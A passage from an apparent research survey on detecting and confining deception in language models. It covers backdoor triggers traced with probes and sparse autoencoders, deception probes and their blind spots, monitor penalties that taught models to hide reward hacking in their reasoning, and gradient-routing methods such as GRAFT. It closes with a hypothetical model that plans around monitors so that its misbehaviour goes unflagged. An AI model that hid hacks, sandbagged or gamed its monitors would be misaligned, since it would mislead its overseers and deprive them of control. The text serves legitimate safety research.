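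From then on, the signal depends on that one position. When the researchers corrupted the position at any single layer, the switch to French disappeared. The signal is concentrated there partly because of the architecture. A transformer predicts the next token from the last position, so anything that influences the prediction must eventually reach that position. The position holds 4,096 numbers, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them carry the signal.

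Each layer had its own probe, built from 30 pairs of English and French sentences with the same meaning. The probes detected ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, they gave French almost no probability in layers 17 to 26, and a probability near 1 only at the end of the network.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is perpendicular to the direction the model normally uses for French, so the probes miss it, much as the evenly weighted probe missed the mixed-sign signal in the example with 10,000 units. But they note that the differences between the French and English sentences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, the natural French direction is poorly defined, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. The corruption experiments show that the signal was present, and the probes missed it,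 but this geometric explanation is less certain.

A simpler explanation is that the probes may have learned to recognize the language of the text so far. In the sentences used to fit them, that is also the language of the words about to follow, so a probe could learn either. A triggered prompt is English text that is about to continue in French, so if the probes had learned the language of the text so far, "English" was the correct output.

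*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in truth probes. When a model answers honestly, the correct answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on honest examples could learn to track either. In its experiments, such probes tracked the correct answer in the middle layers and reversed only in later layers. A score below chance, like some of those in the experiments by Moustafa and colleagues, therefore doesn't show that a model no longer represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends fitting probes on both honest and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist.

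Finally, the last MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words. An overseer who knew all this could stop the backdoor by corrupting the bottleneck, but the model also needs that position to continue the text sensibly. When the bottleneck was corrupted with random noise, six out of ten test outputs contained repeated characters, code fragments or similar garbage. Replacing the trigger with common English words did less damage and still removed about 95% of its effect, but corrupting the last trigger position could produce nonsense with either method. The researchers didn't measure this damage at scale. Like the known neurons in run B of the loan network, the bottleneck has other functions besides the one an overseer would want to disable.

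### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for something smaller to remove. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of the same 8B model and a 1B version. Then they searched for features that were active at the end of triggered prompts but not in translation requests or ordinary text. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fall on triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. The F1 score combines them, with 1 as a perfect result:

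F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Two further tests measured how much the features control the model's output language. In the ablation test, the researchers zeroed up to ten of the best features and recorded how far the rate of French or German output fell. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without the trigger and recorded how often the model switched language. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model.

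| Trigger | Source of the features | F1 | Fall after ablation, in points | Switched by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 | 89% |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 4 | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 92 | 0% |

The best figures in a table row can come from different autoencoders, but one residual-stream autoencoder achieved nearly all of the French results by itself. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999, ablation reduced French output from 82% to 3%, and steering produced French 89% of the time.

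The route that Kulumba and colleagues traced may explain why all three places worked for detection but only one worked for control. By layer 15, the early heads have written the signal into the residual stream. Any later head or MLP that reads the stream can respond to the signal, but removing that response leaves the signal in the stream for later layers. Ablating residual features removes the signal from what those layers read.

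This was also more selective than corrupting the whole position. In two of the strongest runs, the model went back to English on 89% of prompts with the French trigger and 97% with the German one. However, an automatic language identifier would probably count bad English as English.

German was easy to suppress but almost impossible to induce. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data, less than 1% of which was German. In one of the autoencoders, the same feature was also the best detector for both triggers, so that feature alone can't determine which language the model uses. Inducing a behaviour requires supplying everything it depends on, whereas disrupting just one of those things is enough to suppress it.

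Features near the end of the network can be traces of a decision already made. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on such prompts. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. But French output rose from 71% to 77% when the researchers ablated it along with two others, so an auditor who relied on the estimate would have deleted the wrong features.

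All this assumes that the auditor has the trigger. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that didn't contain it. At layer 15, some of the features could steer the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. However, passing the activations through those autoencoders alone reduced triggered French to 16% and triggered German to zero, so they couldn't test ablation properly. At layer 26, ablation lowered French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. But they still used triggered prompts to choose the features.

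### The same gap in deception probes

*Decodability is Not Causality* tests whether a probe for truth reads the features that a model uses when it lies. The researchers gave a 9B model factual statements and told it to judge them incorrectly, which it did about 60% of the time. A truth probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's score into contributions from separate features:

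probe score ≈ Σ *fᵢ* (*w*·*dᵢ*)

Here *fᵢ* is the activity of feature *i*, *dᵢ* is its direction, and *w* is the probe's weight vector. The researchers ranked the features by the absolute value of *w*·*dᵢ*, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

Switching off 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and switching off 54 changed 27%. Switching off a matched set from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with the shared features changing 12.2% of the answers and the probe's features changing 8.5%.

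The paper's title overstates this result. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers, so the direction affected behaviour. The weak step was ranking features by alignment with the probe, which ignores how active they are. A feature with alignment 3 and activity 0.1 contributes 0.3 to the score, while one with alignment 1 and activity 5 contributes 5. When the researchers also accounted for activity, 16 features were enough to change 17.6% of the answers.

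The changes also did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. An overseer who deleted these features would have had a model that still lied and said "False" more often.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* studies deception more directly, in a 70B model that sometimes deceived users when a scenario gave it an incentive, without any instruction to do so. Probes applied to the reply detected this spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.98, while probes applied to the last token before the reply reached only 0.60. But the most effective directions for steering came from that earlier position. Subtracting a spontaneous-deception direction derived there turned 86% of the model's fabrications into honest replies, compared with 35% for random directions. These percentages are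 rough because the number of fabrications was small.

These results can be consistent because a difference between two averages may be too small to classify individual replies but still point in a useful direction. This experiment then amplified the difference by scaling it to a standard length. An auditor might therefore have to read activations at one position and intervene at another.

### How probes do on new kinds of deception

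Probes usually have to detect deception that differs from their training examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in an 8B model. Its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading scenarios and 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the new situations reached between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain usable information about the deception.

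They then described the activations with 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and searched for the components that helped most on each new situation. With only 8 to 15 of these, a probe trained only on role-play nearly matched the probes trained on the new situations. This is an upper bound, because the search used labelled examples from those situations. The components the original probe relied on most did no better than the full set, so that probe had apparently learned things specific to role-play.

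A language model read examples from both ends of each component and, without seeing the new situations, picked 19 components that seemed likely to transfer. Using them raised the AUROC on the harder insider-trading scenario from 0.71 to 0.88, closing 78% of the gap to the search's result. On sandbagging, they closed 25% of the gap. Yoo and Skapars didn't ablate the components, so the components may reflect the behavior without causing it.

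This is encouraging for localization. If training confined deception to designated units, developers would already know which small part of the activations to give a probe and could leave out much of what misled this one. The benefit depends on different kinds of deception using the same units.

Labels also limit what a probe can learn. Many deception probes learn whether an instruction was deceptive, which isn't the same as whether the model lied. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives the agreement between these labels as

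agreement = ½ [(1 − *d*_honest) + *d*_deceptive]

where each *d* is the rate of lying under that instruction. If a model lies 5% of the time under honest instructions and 60% under deceptive ones, the two labels agree in only 77.5% of cases. Training separate probes for particular kinds of deception helps somewhat. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a better match raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.37 to 0.70.

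Probes can do far better when they are more flexible and trained on more varied data. *Telling FIBS* trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and tested them on eight models that had been fine-tuned, either for the paper or by others, to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The words of a denial don't reveal whether it is a lie, because another model could truthfully say the same thing. A probe that combined many layers and tokens still reached an AUROC between 0.90 and nearly 1 on five of the eight models. However, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

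One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model behaves as a different persona with free users, and that this persona may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the denial might not be a lie, but the hidden goal would still be in the weights, and a probe can't detect it there until something activates it. Localization would have an advantage here because developers can delete designated parameters whether or not they are active.

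Seven of those models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which had reported much worse results with other detectors. Two activation probes and a method based on the model's output probabilities reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 when a prompt told a model to lie, but only 0.50–0.65 on models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so 0.5 is chance. Unlike AUROC, it depends on a fixed threshold, which may explain some of the difference from *Telling FIBS*. Cooney and colleagues also corrected an error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had calibrated a well-known deception probe in 2025. After the correction, the probe caught 73% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, down from at least 96%.

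Results on spontaneous deception conflict too. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors scored 0.90–1.00 on instructed deception but only 0.53–0.72 on spontaneous deception. In *Asymmetries*, a probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.92 on spontaneous deception. The two studies used different scenarios, and we can't safely use either result to predict performance in a third scenario.

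### From a high AUROC to a usable alarm

Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for false claims that caught only 18.9% of deceptive runs on AgentDecept at a 1% false-positive rate, despite an AUROC of 0.979. When they added probes for omissions and evasive wording, the AUROC fell to 0.943, and the combined detector caught 17.9% of deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate and 74.4% at 5%. The combined test had 39 deceptive runs, only two more than the test for false claims, so it provides very little evidence about deception by omission or evasion.

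These false-positive rates are per turn, but an overseer would care more about how many honest runs raise a flag. The AUROC compares whole runs, so it sets an upper limit on that number. A value of 0.979 means that, on average, 2.1% of honest runs scored higher than a given deceptive run. At the strictest threshold, 81% of the deceptive runs scored too low to raise a flag, so every honest run that raised one scored higher than all of them. This means at most 2.1% ÷ 0.81, or about 2.6%, of the honest runs raised a flag, much lower than the 15% that independent false alarms would produce.

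A false positive rate of a few percent is still a lot when deception is rare. Suppose a model deceives in 20 runs out of 1,000. At the strictest threshold, the probe would catch about 4 of them and might flag as many as 25 honest runs. At the 2% threshold, it would catch about 11 and might flag as many as 48 honest runs. An overseer could review that many flagged runs by hand, but would still miss almost half of the deceptive runs.

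### What an auditor of a localized model would need to read

If developers have used gradient routing, an auditor can start with the designated units, but the language triggers suggest that this wouldn't be enough. The auditor would also need to read the residual stream after those units, where later layers pick up the signal, both at the end of the prompt and during the reply. The auditor should also read the rest of the network, in case some of the deception developed outside the designated units. Before choosing any of these signals to remove, the auditor would have to ablate it and see whether the deception stops.

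In a model trained only to be sparse, the auditor has no known direction to start from and needs a detector that doesn't depend on one. Measuring how far activations lie from normal ones may not be enough. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that, in one test on a language model with a backdoor, two detectors of this kind gave nearly random results, while one based on attribution, which estimates what an output depends on, gave nearly perfect results.

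There seems to be no direct comparison of deception probes on localized and ordinary models. Cloud and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim all studied networks trained for routing or sparsity, but none measured whether probes detect deception more reliably in these networks. To find out, researchers would have to train matched models on the same deceptive behaviour, with and without localization, and compare the share of deceptive runs that equally good probes catch at the same false-positive rate. They would need to score the designated units and the rest of the network separately, because localization could make deception easier to detect in one and harder in the other.

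## Whether the training signal teaches a model to conceal

During training, developers can penalize whatever an imperfect monitor flags, or they can leave the reward unchanged and use the flags only to decide which parameters learn from each example, a method called routing. In experiments on reward hacking, penalties have taught models to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, while routing has mostly avoided this. These experiments use reward hacking as a stand-in for deception, and the most detailed of them were deliberately run in settings where penalties fail.

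Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns an average reward of 0.6 and a hack earns 1. The monitor recognizes one kind of hack and misses another. If developers subtract 1 for each flagged hack, the recognizable kind earns 0 but the other kind still earns 1, so training favours the hack that the monitor misses. If they use the flags only to route updates to designated parameters, both kinds earn 1 and the model gains nothing by switching between them. Hacking still earns more than an honest attempt, so developers have to delete the designated parameters after training.

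### A penalty on written reasoning

Google produced an example of the first approach by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

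If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An overseer counting suspicious words would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run without visibility into the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the penalized run. That run was small, however, and was not part of training any production model. The model need not have intended to hide anything. Reasoning without the telltale words was less likely to be penalized, so training reinforced it.

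The result is closer to deception than most stand-ins for it, because someone who relied on the reasoning would have formed a false belief about the solution. But Google measured the text and not the activations, so the result doesn't show whether the computation behind the hacks moved or became more compact. A penalty based on an activation probe could put similar pressure on the computation.

### The gridworld experiment

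Cloud and colleagues tried the second approach in 2024, with a network of only 273,000 parameters. It controlled an agent on a five-by-five grid with two special squares, Diamond and Ghost. An episode ended when the agent reached either square or made 32 moves. The researchers wanted it to reach Diamond, but in most episodes the reward system couldn't detect which square the agent had reached. The agent could see when it was under oversight.

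With ordinary training, the agent lost a point for reaching the Ghost square under oversight, meaning that the trainer could identify the square. It gained a point for reaching Diamond, or for reaching Ghost without oversight. It learned to avoid Ghost only under oversight. The routed network had an expert for each square and a gate that mixed their outputs. Episodes under oversight updated only the expert for the square reached and trained the gate to use that expert. All other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers used the Diamond expert alone.

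This agent beat the baselines with labels for only 1% of episodes. With labels for 5%, it did about as well as the other methods with 30%. Training only on the labelled episodes, a form of data filtering, failed to produce a competent agent when labels were scarce.

People who later reran the experiment found a simpler method that did about as well as routing. The ordinary agent performed well for a while before it learned to exploit the missing labels, so they stopped its training early. They set aside some of the labelled episodes, tested the agent on them periodically, and kept the version with the best score. This did slightly worse than routing when 1% of episodes had labels, but the two methods performed about equally at most of the label rates tested. The comparison is approximate because they read some of the routing results off a published graph by eye.

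Early stopping needs a representative set of correctly labelled episodes. The gridworld provides one because its labels are always right and fall on random episodes. If a monitor never flags a certain kind of misbehaviour, a test based on its flags will miss it too, and the version of the model with the best score may be the one that has switched to that kind. Early stopping also doesn't produce a known set of parameters that overseers can monitor or delete. The gridworld result is therefore weak evidence that routing is necessary, but early stopping probably wouldn't work with a monitor that consistently misses one kind of misbehaviour.

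### How GRAFT uses a monitor

Ward and colleagues tested routing with monitors of that kind. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), starts with a pretrained model, freezes its weights, and adds two small adapters to the MLP in each layer:

output = MLP(*x*) + *R*(*x*) + *F*(*x*)

The retain adapter, *R*, should learn the wanted behaviour. The forget adapter, *F*, contains the designated parameters and should learn the unwanted behaviour. In an 8B model, each adapter had 64 neurons per layer, and together they increased the parameter count by about 0.7%. Neither affects the output until training begins.

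In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and training makes the better ones more likely. GRAFT scores each answer by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of unflagged answers) ÷ standard deviation of all rewards

Both averages are taken within the group. Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. GRAFT treats three kinds of answer differently:

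- **Unflagged answers:** both adapters run, and both learn.
- **Flagged answers:** both adapters run, but only the forget adapter learns, with its gradient doubled.
- **Anchor answers:** only the retain adapter runs and learns, usually on a separate task that offers no opportunity to hack.

In terms of the gradients from each kind of answer, the two updates are

*R* update ∝ unflagged + 0 × flagged + anchor

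*F* update ∝ unflagged + 2 × flagged

The doubling matters for concealment because blocking the retain adapter halves the number of parameters that learn from a flagged hack. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks more weakly than unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty on flagged hacks. A standard optimizer would also cancel much of the effect of multiplying gradients by 0 and 2, because it rescales each parameter's updates according to the size of its recent gradients. GRAFT avoids this by basing the rescaling on what the gradients would have been without routing.

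The average leaves out flagged answers for a different reason. Including them can make the retain adapter learn more from failures than from successes, which Ward and colleagues found made it unstable. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the monitor flags the first. The standard deviation is 0.5. With the ordinary average of 0.5, the three unflagged answers would have advantages of 1, −1 and −1. GRAFT instead uses the unflagged average of 1/3, which gives them advantages of about 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, which sum to zero.

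Anchor training is included because developers will eventually release the model without its forget adapter. The other updates always run both adapters together, so they never directly improve the released version's output.

The type of adapter also affects localization. Ward and colleagues found that low-rank adapters separated the behaviours less well than parallel MLP adapters. When two low-rank adapters correct the same weight table, an unflagged answer tends to push both in similar directions. Parallel MLP adapters each have their own neurons, so they can learn different things from the same answer.

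### An 8B model and a monitor with a blind spot

The main experiment used arithmetic puzzles presented as a programming task. The model could earn full reward without solving the puzzle by using any of several kinds of hack. The monitor caught every example of one kind and none of the others. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples from the task, which made it more likely to discover hacks during training. After fine-tuning, it hacked on 4.7% of prompts.

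| Version of the model | Share of answers with a hack | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | – |
| Penalty for flagged hacks | about 26%, all undetected | 3 |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% | 3 |
| GRAFT before deletion | up to 38% (detectable hacks) | 8 |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% | 8 |
| GRAFT without anchor training, after deletion | 0.4% | 3 |

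The penalty eliminated the detectable hacks, and its size made little difference to the overall pattern. Ward and colleagues also worked out which model a developer would choose if they saw only the reward and the detectable hack rate. The developer would pick a penalized model that actually hacked on 28% of prompts over every other model except those trained with GRAFT.

The comparison without routing shows that deleting an adapter doesn't by itself explain the low hack rate. Anchor training doesn't explain it either, since the version without anchor training hacked no more often. On a form of the task where hacking was impossible, the GRAFT model solved 79.2% of the puzzles and the starting model 60.2%, a gain of 19 percentage points, though the paper's main text gives roughly 16.

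Two other methods encourage the unwanted behaviour during training and then remove the encouragement. Inoculation prompting tells or permits the model to hack, while preventative steering adds a hacking direction to its activations. Both reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and models trained with either method solved fewer puzzles than those trained with GRAFT. However, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT in a version of the experiment where only half the prompts allowed hacking. Ward and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for GRAFT but not separately for inoculation prompting, so the main comparison may overstate GRAFT's advantage.

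The forget adapter learned more than the one kind of hack the monitor could detect. On another set of programming problems, the model hacked 39.6% of the time with the adapter attached and 9.9% without it, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. Most of the hacks were of a kind that hadn't been possible in training. This is encouraging for using the method on deception, because the designated parameters would need to learn more than the lies developers can recognize.

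But that generalization depended heavily on how the problem was presented. Ward and colleagues tried five versions of the prompts that were less like the training prompts. In four of them, the hack rate with the forget adapter attached stayed within about two percentage points of the starting model's, and deleting the adapter lowered performance on the real task by 3 to 7 points.

### Six toy tasks

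The researchers also trained a 135-million-parameter model on six simple tasks, such as sorting numbers, adding them, and answering questions about objects. In one task, the reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for each of four filler words, three of which the monitor recognized. Half the prompts in each task offered no reward for hacking, so the model could still learn the real task.

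Penalizing the hacks a monitor flagged, or filtering them out, left the model using almost only hacks the monitor couldn't detect. With GRAFT, the full model hacked but didn't learn to prefer those hacks. After deletion, it hacked less than models trained with any other method tested and did better than the starting model on the real tasks. The results are averages over three training runs per task.

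The monitor still affected some of the reward in these experiments. The researchers had trouble finding suitable anchor tasks for such a small model, so they used the same task with only the retain adapter attached and penalized hacks the monitor flagged. Anchor answers made up 128 of the 640 answers in each batch. In another test, they used the prompts without a hacking reward as anchors, which removed the need for a penalty. The released model still didn't hack, but its improvement on the real tasks might have come from the anchors alone.

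The success also depended on which hacks the monitor could detect. Swapping the detectable and undetectable hacks made little difference on two tasks, but on the addition task, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time after the swap. This matters more for deception than the average result, because developers wouldn't get to choose which lies they could recognize.

Missing flags were less of a problem when they were random. Ward and colleagues made the monitor ignore up to 90% of the hacks it would otherwise have caught. GRAFT still led to less hacking than a penalty in every task and often removed most of the hacking, but it often did worse on the real task.

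Without anchor training, performance on the real task fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks and below the starting model's in another. Anchoring therefore seems to matter more for keeping the released model competent than for suppressing hacks. In a harder version of the sorting task, the full model hacked on every prompt, including those where hacking earned no reward, so it never learned to sort. A penalty worked slightly better there because it gave the model a reason to try something else.

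### Training on recorded work by other models

The largest experiment trained a 32B model to imitate recordings of other AI systems doing programming tasks, so the model did not learn by trying out its own solutions. Half the recordings contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. Each labelled recording updated only the forget adapter. Of the remaining recordings, about 44% contained hacks, and a random 1% served as anchors.

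The researchers tested each model on 99 new tasks, with and without an explicit instruction to exploit weaknesses in the grading. With the instruction, the GRAFT model never hacked. The original model and a model trained with every hack filtered out each hacked on roughly 30% of tasks, and a model with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks legitimately as the model trained with every hack filtered out.

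Without the prompt, the benefit of routing was less clear. With nearly every method, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the two-adapter model without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. Each result came from a single training run, and even zero hacks in 99 attempts is consistent with a true hacking rate of about 3%.

Oddly, the GRAFT model hacked less than one that had never seen a hack in this training. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an explicit instruction to find weaknesses might not be desirable. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the retain adapter learned to counteract the forget adapter. The forget adapter would have pushed the full model towards hacking, even when the model was learning to imitate honest work. The retain adapter would then have kept opposing hacking after the researchers deleted the forget adapter.

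Cloud and colleagues had the same worry about the negative learning rates in their first language models. A relearning test would help show whether the GRAFT model never learned to hack or merely suppresses hacking, but Ward and colleagues did not run one.

### Why the released model hacks so little

Flagged hacks never update the retain adapter, but unflagged ones do. Data filtering likewise lets only unflagged hacks update the whole model, and in the toy tasks it produced a model that hacked in undetected ways. Something about training alongside the forget adapter must therefore protect the retain adapter from the unflagged hacks. Ward and colleagues propose three explanations.

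A model that already earns full reward through a detectable hack has little incentive to explore others. This is apparently why the undetectable kinds never became common in the 8B experiment. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the forget adapter would have captured them. Deleting the adapter would also remove the detectable hack and restore the incentive to explore, so the undetectable hacks might appear if the developer then continued training on the same task.

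The forget adapter may inoculate the retain adapter by making the full model likely to produce an unflagged hack before the retain adapter has learned anything about it. Training then has less error to correct. When a model is trained to imitate text, the push on the correct token's raw score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the forget adapter raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

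Through absorption, more of the update may go to the forget adapter even if the total update stays the same size. That adapter already contains features useful for hacking, so training can strengthen them instead of building new ones in the retain adapter.

Cloud and colleagues' original account of absorption combines the last two effects. Ward and colleagues would use "inoculation" for the shrinking error in the loan network example, and "absorption" only for a change in how the network divides the remaining learning.

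Less exploration can't explain the 32B result, because the recordings were fixed in advance. It also can't explain the results on toy tasks where the full model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training. The main evidence on inoculation comes from comparing GRAFT with an adapter that learned only from the labelled hacks and then stayed frozen while a second adapter learned from everything else. GRAFT did better, so a fixed inoculation doesn't account for the whole result. However, an adapter that keeps learning might still inoculate the model more effectively than a frozen one, without any absorption in the narrower sense.

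The evidence for absorption itself is weak. In exploratory tests on toy tasks, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong difference in gradient size between adapters that Shilov and colleagues reported for SGTM. The SGTM result came from small models trained from scratch on Spanish and English. The two languages use different words, and the designated parameters could specialize early. A pretrained model's frozen weights already contain most of the useful features, so both adapters can use them. This might explain why the results differ, but nobody has tested it.

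The null result doesn't rule out absorption, because the direction of an update may matter as much as its size. But reward hacking is a closer stand-in for deception than Spanish is, and the evidence for absorption is weaker for stand-ins that more closely resemble deception.

### When a penalty may still be better

GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than a penalty did. Unflagged answers update both adapters, so the forget adapter may also learn useful skills, which the model loses when developers delete that adapter. A hack-free anchor task may also be hard to find for realistic work. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that people can check thoroughly.

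They don't think developers should always prefer routing. A penalty makes sense if the monitor is reliable and slower learning would be a serious drawback. Developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing, but would need to keep at least one out of training to check the finished model independently.

The experiments also don't show how often penalties teach models to hack undetected. The researchers selected tasks and monitors for which this happened, and the monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments followed simple rules. Developers are more likely to use language models as monitors, and these might have less predictable blind spots. The reinforcement-learning tasks all ended after a single reply, so they didn't test a model that could mislead an overseer over a long conversation.

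### Routing without labels

Even a monitor that reliably catches one kind of deception may be hard to build. In July 2026, an independent researcher tried to replace the monitor with a direction calculated from about 20 pairs of programming solutions, each with one honest solution and one hack. The direction was the average difference between the activations for the hack and the honest solution. If an example's gradient or activations pointed in that direction, training would route the example to an adapter that the researcher would later delete.

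In a 4B model, the hack rate after deletion was zero, compared with 32% without routing. But a direction calculated from text about vampires and werewolves also reduced it to zero, and a random direction reduced it to 9%.

The researcher traced this to a shortcut to save computing time. To make the model discover hacking sooner, the researcher had added hacks from another source to the first 30 training batches, while the honest solutions all came from the model. A direction could therefore separate the other source's text from the model's own without detecting hacking. Deception datasets could easily have the same flaw if, for example, people write the lies and the model writes the honest replies.

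After removing this difference, the researcher measured how well such directions could identify hacks, using a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision. None of the directions made without labels scored above 0.45 out of 1, and even the best direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69. Precision seemed to matter more than catching every hack because absorption might compensate for missed hacks, while a false alarm would send useful learning to parameters that developers intend to delete. No one had tested how many false alarms routing can tolerate.

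The researcher then tried a method with no routing step. They split a low-rank adapter into two halves and started one in the hacking direction and the other in the opposite direction, hoping that each kind of learning would end up in the matching half. Deleting the hacking half reduced the hack rate from 53% to 19.5%. But when the researcher reversed the two starting directions as a control, the released model hacked 22% of the time and solved slightly fewer problems honestly. The similar hack rates suggest that much of the improvement may have come from deleting half of the adapter, regardless of that half's starting direction.

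### Inoculation adapters and behaviour behind triggers

The frozen adapter that Ward and colleagues used for comparison is called an inoculation adapter. Developers first train it only on examples of the unwanted behaviour. They then attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on data that teach both wanted and unwanted behaviour. If the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. After training, developers remove the frozen adapter.

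This method has an advantage over inoculation prompting when an instruction can't reliably produce the unwanted behaviour, or when the model doesn't yet have the capability. Its developers tested it in nine settings with five model families. On average, it suppressed unwanted traits better than other methods, but it preserved less of the wanted behaviour than some of them. Results varied a good deal between settings, and the developers had designed three of the settings to be difficult for inoculation prompting.

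They also tested for a problem other researchers had found earlier in 2026. Methods that seem to remove a broad pattern of misbehaviour can leave it intact behind contextual triggers. For instance, a model trained with an inoculation prompt may behave well without the prompt but misbehave when it sees a similar one. In three settings, prompts related to the original instruction or to the training task brought back strong misbehaviour in models trained this way. The basic inoculation adapter created no new triggers that the tests could detect.

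The developers also tried variants that learned when to reduce the frozen adapter's influence. These preserved more of the wanted behaviour, but the misbehaviour returned in more contexts, usually more weakly than after inoculation prompting. Direct requests for the unwanted behaviour also often produced more of it than in a model trained only on safe data. The developers had not tested reinforcement learning, where they expected an attached adapter to distort exploration.

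A behaviour that survives only behind a trigger gives overseers false assurance, much as a backdoor does. This could also happen with routing. During training, the retain adapter runs alongside an active forget adapter, so it might learn a behaviour that appears only when the forget adapter contributes a certain signal. Deleting the forget adapter would remove the usual source of that signal, but an unusual input might recreate it.

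The model trained with GRAFT refused to hack when explicitly told to, which is evidence against this, though the test used only one such prompt. Models trained with inoculation adapters were more likely to comply with direct requests, so the two methods may leave the rest of the model in different states. To find out whether triggers could still elicit the routed deception, an overseer would have to test the model in far more contexts than the monitor's training examples cover.

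### If the model knew what would be deleted

The case for routing depends on the model not trying to influence what its retained parameters learn. GRAFT's reward doesn't encourage this, since a flagged hack earns as much as an unflagged one. But a model with goals that extend beyond the current task might care about its behaviour after training. If it knew that flagged examples would update only parameters that developers planned to delete, it could misbehave in ways that wouldn't be flagged, so that training would store the behaviour in the retained parameters.

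No experiment appears to have tested this. The gridworld agent could see when it was under oversight, but it had no information about the later deletion and apparently couldn't plan for it. Ward and colleagues' models didn't learn to prefer undetectable hacks during GRAFT, but nobody had told them that flagged hacks would update different parameters. A related possibility is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately changes what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome.

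A model would need to predict the monitor's verdict and know how the developers used it, but it wouldn't need to control its gradients directly. A capable model might learn how the verdict was used from published descriptions of the method. Extra checks on a random sample could make its predictions less reliable. But if the model could reliably recognize what the monitor misses, it could keep its deceptive examples out of the flagged group, and routing couldn't confine them to the designated parameters.

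Methods like GRAFT start with a finished model, freeze its original weights, and delete only part of what it learns afterwards. If the model already had the goals and knowledge it needed to plan around training, those would remain in the frozen weights.
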